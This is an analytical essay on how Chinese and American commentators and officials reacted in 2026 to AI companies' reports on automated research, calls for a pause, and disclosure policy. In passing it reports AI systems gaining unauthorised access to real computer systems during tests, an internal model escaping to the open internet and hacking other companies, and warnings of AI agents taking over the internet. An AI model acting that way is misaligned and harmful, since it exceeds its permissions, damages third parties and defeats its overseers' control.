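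Secrecy could not easily have prevented the alarm, because a company cannot sell a model without revealing that it exists. Later Chinese releases, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, led people in Washington and Silicon Valley to ask again who was winning.

### Anthropic's report on automated research

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in *When AI builds itself* how much of its own research and engineering Claude now does. Outsiders could not have measured this. The company is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

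By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

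Claude had also improved at a standard test of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Its speedup rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Claude was less impressive at deciding what to do next. When Anthropic picked moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, its best model suggested a better step 64 per cent of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

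Anthropic wanted the world to have "the option" of slowing or pausing work, and expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It did not ask anyone to stop immediately. The report says companies in several countries would have to take part, but it never mentions China.

Fortune (2026) wrote the next day that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Two weeks later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) called Anthropic's report a "pause initiative" and noted that the company had filed confidentially for a stock listing three days before publishing it. The paper argued that figures meant to warn of danger also advertised Anthropic's technical lead to investors. It added that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the report.

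The listing is a good reason to wonder about Anthropic's motives, but it does not show that the figures are wrong. The caveats also make the report less effective as an advertisement.

The Fudan analysts also objected on geopolitical grounds, because they thought that no major state would willingly slow down and that a pause based on an agreement between companies could become a rhetorical tool in the competition between states. They described Anthropic as deeply embedded in American national security, citing a newspaper report that its engineers were helping the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations.

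Yet they did not treat Anthropic as speaking for the American government. They reported that the company had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, that the defence secretary had then labelled it a supply-chain risk, and that it had gone to court. They presented the views of the White House, OpenAI and independent critics separately.

The Fudan analysts drew much of their suspicion from Americans. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suppress cheaper competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The AI specialist Gary Marcus called the report a "bait and switch", because faster programming under human supervision is very different from AI that improves itself. Because Americans argued in the open, the analysts got a fairly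 accurate picture of the disagreement, and they sided with the critics.

The reception in Washington was mixed. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) thought that Anthropic was right to issue the warning and had understated the danger, but doubted that China would join a pause. Goldstein wrote that China's interest in safeguards was largely an attempt to reduce America's advantage. The Fudan analysts were similarly suspicious of an American company's motives.

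Both articles also got the 52-fold figure wrong. The Fudan analysts wrote that a skilled researcher typically needs four to eight hours to achieve that speedup, but Anthropic had given that time for a fourfold speedup. This mistake makes Claude look less capable than it does in the report. Goldstein made Claude look more capable by writing that it could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months before, when the test measured how much it could speed up other code. Both articles also said the report predicted recursive self-improvement in about two years, but the report gives no date. Jack Clark, one of its two authors, had separately put the chance at about 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

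Both articles misread technical facts, which is easy to do with unfamiliar measurements. Neither made the error that sceptics of openness usually describe, which is mistaking a private opinion for government policy.

Official action in June is hard to attribute to the report. A White House order favouring voluntary cooperation with AI companies came two days before the report, so it cannot have been a reaction. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Fudan analysts joked that President Trump and his commerce secretary might have read the report closely. The Commerce order was more likely a response to the release of the two models three days earlier, since it applied only to them.

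### The pacing debate

In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. The letter offered no specific support for its claims. A report on the letter by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found evidence that AI companies were automating their research quickly, but less evidence about how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be.

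Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted far more attention. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he was leaving because both companies were "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views by 17 September, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He believed these measures could significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, but accepted that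 controlling the pace of AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation.

These aims do not necessarily conflict, since in some models of AI races a developer with a secure lead can be more careful. But the developer who is behind has no reason to welcome the plan. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted.

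The table shows the main reactions over the next two days, as reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). The Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper.

| Who | Response | Type of reaction | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman and Elon Musk | Endorsed the essay | Slow down | A general slowdown would also restrain their competitors |
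| President Trump | Said America was leading China and "whoever wins AI wins" | Keep racing, and dismiss the warnings | His administration already preferred voluntary measures |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Called for cooperation and condemned "fearmongering" | Negotiate, with criticism | A summit with Trump was due on 24 September |
| Global Times editorial | Called the essay a "Cold War playbook" | Dismiss | Anthropic had urged tougher measures against China in May |

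Some Western commentators thought the plan would help China, while the Global Times saw it as an attempt to contain China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to the slowdown, and the newspaper objected to the restrictions on chips. Because the plan combined both, people in each country had a reason to fear it.

### Did Chinese readers see one American strategy?

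Trump and Amodei disagreed in public about whether to slow down, but Chen (2026) discussed them together in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, along with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson had said that Congress would not lead the way on regulating AI safety and that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

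Grouping the three men was partly fair, because all of them wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, which is probably what a Chinese reader cares about most. Chen also acknowledged the disagreement, telling readers that Americans were having a widening debate about safety and that some technology leaders wanted a slower pace.

People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprint of another Global Times report, comes closer to describing a single strategy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei's position reflected the views of some Americans, "including certain US officials". Liu Shaoshan, a researcher who once worked with Amodei, said talk of a Chinese threat served both American geopolitical aims and AI companies' valuations. The article also quoted Western critics who thought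 Amodei was promoting his company.

The newspaper's reading of the American response seems more selective than confused. It cited American agreement with Amodei as a sign of a shared campaign against China, and American criticism as a sign of his bad faith. The Global Times editorial went further and said the essay's real purpose was to preserve Washington's dominance. That claim is hard to reconcile with the US government's having labelled Anthropic a security risk in February.

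It is less clear whether officials made the same mistake. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was seeking technological hegemony. Stan concluded that the ministry had treated a personal blog post as White House policy. If so, the ministry's mistake was close to the one sceptics of openness predict.

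ABC News connects the ministry's complaint to an accusation made a few days before the essay. The FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said America wanted a monopoly of the AI industry. On this account, the ministry was answering the American government and had not misread the essay. Even if Stan is right, a ministry may find it useful to blame Washington for an essay it knows is private. Only internal Chinese documents could show what officials believed.

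The foreign ministry responded to Amodei only because a reporter asked. Its spokesman gave a general answer about the need for all parties to work together.

The June report and the September essay both warned about fast progress and favoured a slowdown, but only the essay asked for restrictions on China. University analysts were suspicious of the report, while the essay drew a hostile editorial and a public reply from the foreign ministry. Chinese state media had also attacked Anthropic's May policy paper, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised it for advising Washington to slow China's AI development. Demands for restrictions seem to have angered Chinese commentators more than news of American progress did. The comparison is imperfect because the essay also came out shortly before a summit and just after the accusations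 of distillation.

Disclosures of failure got a calmer reception, at least in Chen's article. On 1 September OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Chen cited both as evidence that advanced AI can exceed its developers' limits, and used them to argue that no winner of a race could escape the risks. An admission of failure may be easier to believe than a boast because it hurts the company. But one article is little evidence for a general rule, and Chen's purpose was still to criticise American policy.

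### What the two governments did

Less than two weeks after the "Cold War playbook" editorial, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Hostile commentary did not prevent the agreement. Less of it might have led to a more ambitious agreement, but nothing in the public record shows this.

Amodei's essay probably did not cause the agreement either. Two days after it appeared, The Straits Times reported that the governments were already planning to discuss advanced AI safety in mid-September. Trump agreed to the dialogue even though he had just dismissed calls to slow down, so anyone relying only on his public remarks to predict his policy would have been too pessimistic.

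The two governments described even this short agreement differently. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue with its next exchange due by November, while China's State Council announced an "AI" dialogue that would meet in November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The difference is harmless, but an outsider could not tell from the official texts alone whether China had accepted the term.

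Trump and President Xi Jinping were due to meet again in mid-November at a summit in Shenzhen, where Liu and Widder expected them to continue the dialogue. In the September texts, the two sides commit to exchanging views, but not to slowing down or revealing what their companies are doing internally.

### What companies should publish

The Institute for Progress wants AI companies to publish much more about how they automate their research. This includes how often people review the AI's work, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells. The institute would keep most of this disclosure voluntary, but wants Congress to require companies to publish their plans for managing the risks.

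The best reason to publish is that outsiders must otherwise either trust a company or assume it is exaggerating. Marcus could challenge the June report only because Anthropic had published its evidence. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress has sped up since the Mythos models, but the Institute for Progress compares them with tests by the research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent speedup as of August. A rival who saw only Anthropic's results would have more reason to hurry than one who saw both.

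Better public measurements could also narrow disagreements about the pace of progress. Anthropic says that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling about every four months, while the Institute for Progress says about every seven. If AI starts at tasks that take a person 12 hours, after a year it would reach 96-hour tasks at the first rate and 39-hour tasks at the second. Two governments relying on different estimates would plan for quite different AI capabilities.

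The Institute for Progress thinks the risk that publication will help China is manageable, because leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry's general technical measurements. It would make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies could not match, and would send some sensitive information only to the American government.

This answers the worry that publication gives away technical secrets, but not the worry that it causes alarm. Politicians and investors, who know much less than the companies' engineers, reacted most strongly to DeepSeek. But that alarm came from a product release, which would have happened under any disclosure rule. Regular figures on internal progress might have made the release less of a surprise.

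Confidential reporting to governments is the main alternative to public disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, combines the two. Developers would publish their safety frameworks but send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Regulators could then see details that would be dangerous to publish, and companies would have less reason to leave out embarrassing facts. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's current law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked other companies' systems.

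In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay, Amodei argues that disclosure of any kind is no longer enough. He had supported transparency laws while the risks were uncertain, because the laws would produce evidence for better rules later. He now wants qualified outsiders to test powerful models, including for their ability to automate AI research, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe ones. These proposals address a weakness of disclosure, which can reveal a danger without stopping it.

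Confidential reports to Washington would do more to protect Americans from accidents than to reassure Beijing, which would not see them. The Fudan analysts already regarded the growing use of AI on classified American military networks as an obstacle to any pause, because it makes development harder to observe. More private contact between AI companies and the American government could deepen that concern, even if the contact were about safety.

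Verified exchange between states is meant to let each government check how fast the other's developers are moving. Neither would then have to rely on essays and product launches, and companies could keep their methods from the public. Anthropic's June report says that a credible pause would depend on this kind of checking, but that checking is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and whoever secretly continues could take the lead.

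The Fudan analysts doubt that Anthropic's proposal can work. They point out that no independent body exists to do the checking, that thousands of developers work on AI, and that several generations of models could appear while governments negotiated. The number of developers is a weaker objection than it looks, because the proposal needs only the well-resourced companies at or near the frontier to take part. The shortage of time is more serious, since Anthropic itself says that the inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles took decades to develop.

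The Institute for Progress suggests starting now with a data centre designed so outsiders can verify what happens inside it, and using the dialogue with China to prepare joint measures. Its report also recommends tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese AI companies, so a reader in Beijing could object to it as the Global Times objected to Amodei's essay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked, in comments to ABC News, what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's access to advanced computing.

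The incident channel the two governments agreed on in September requires much less trust. It could let one government explain an AI accident before the other mistook it for an attack, but it would not show either of them whether the other was racing.
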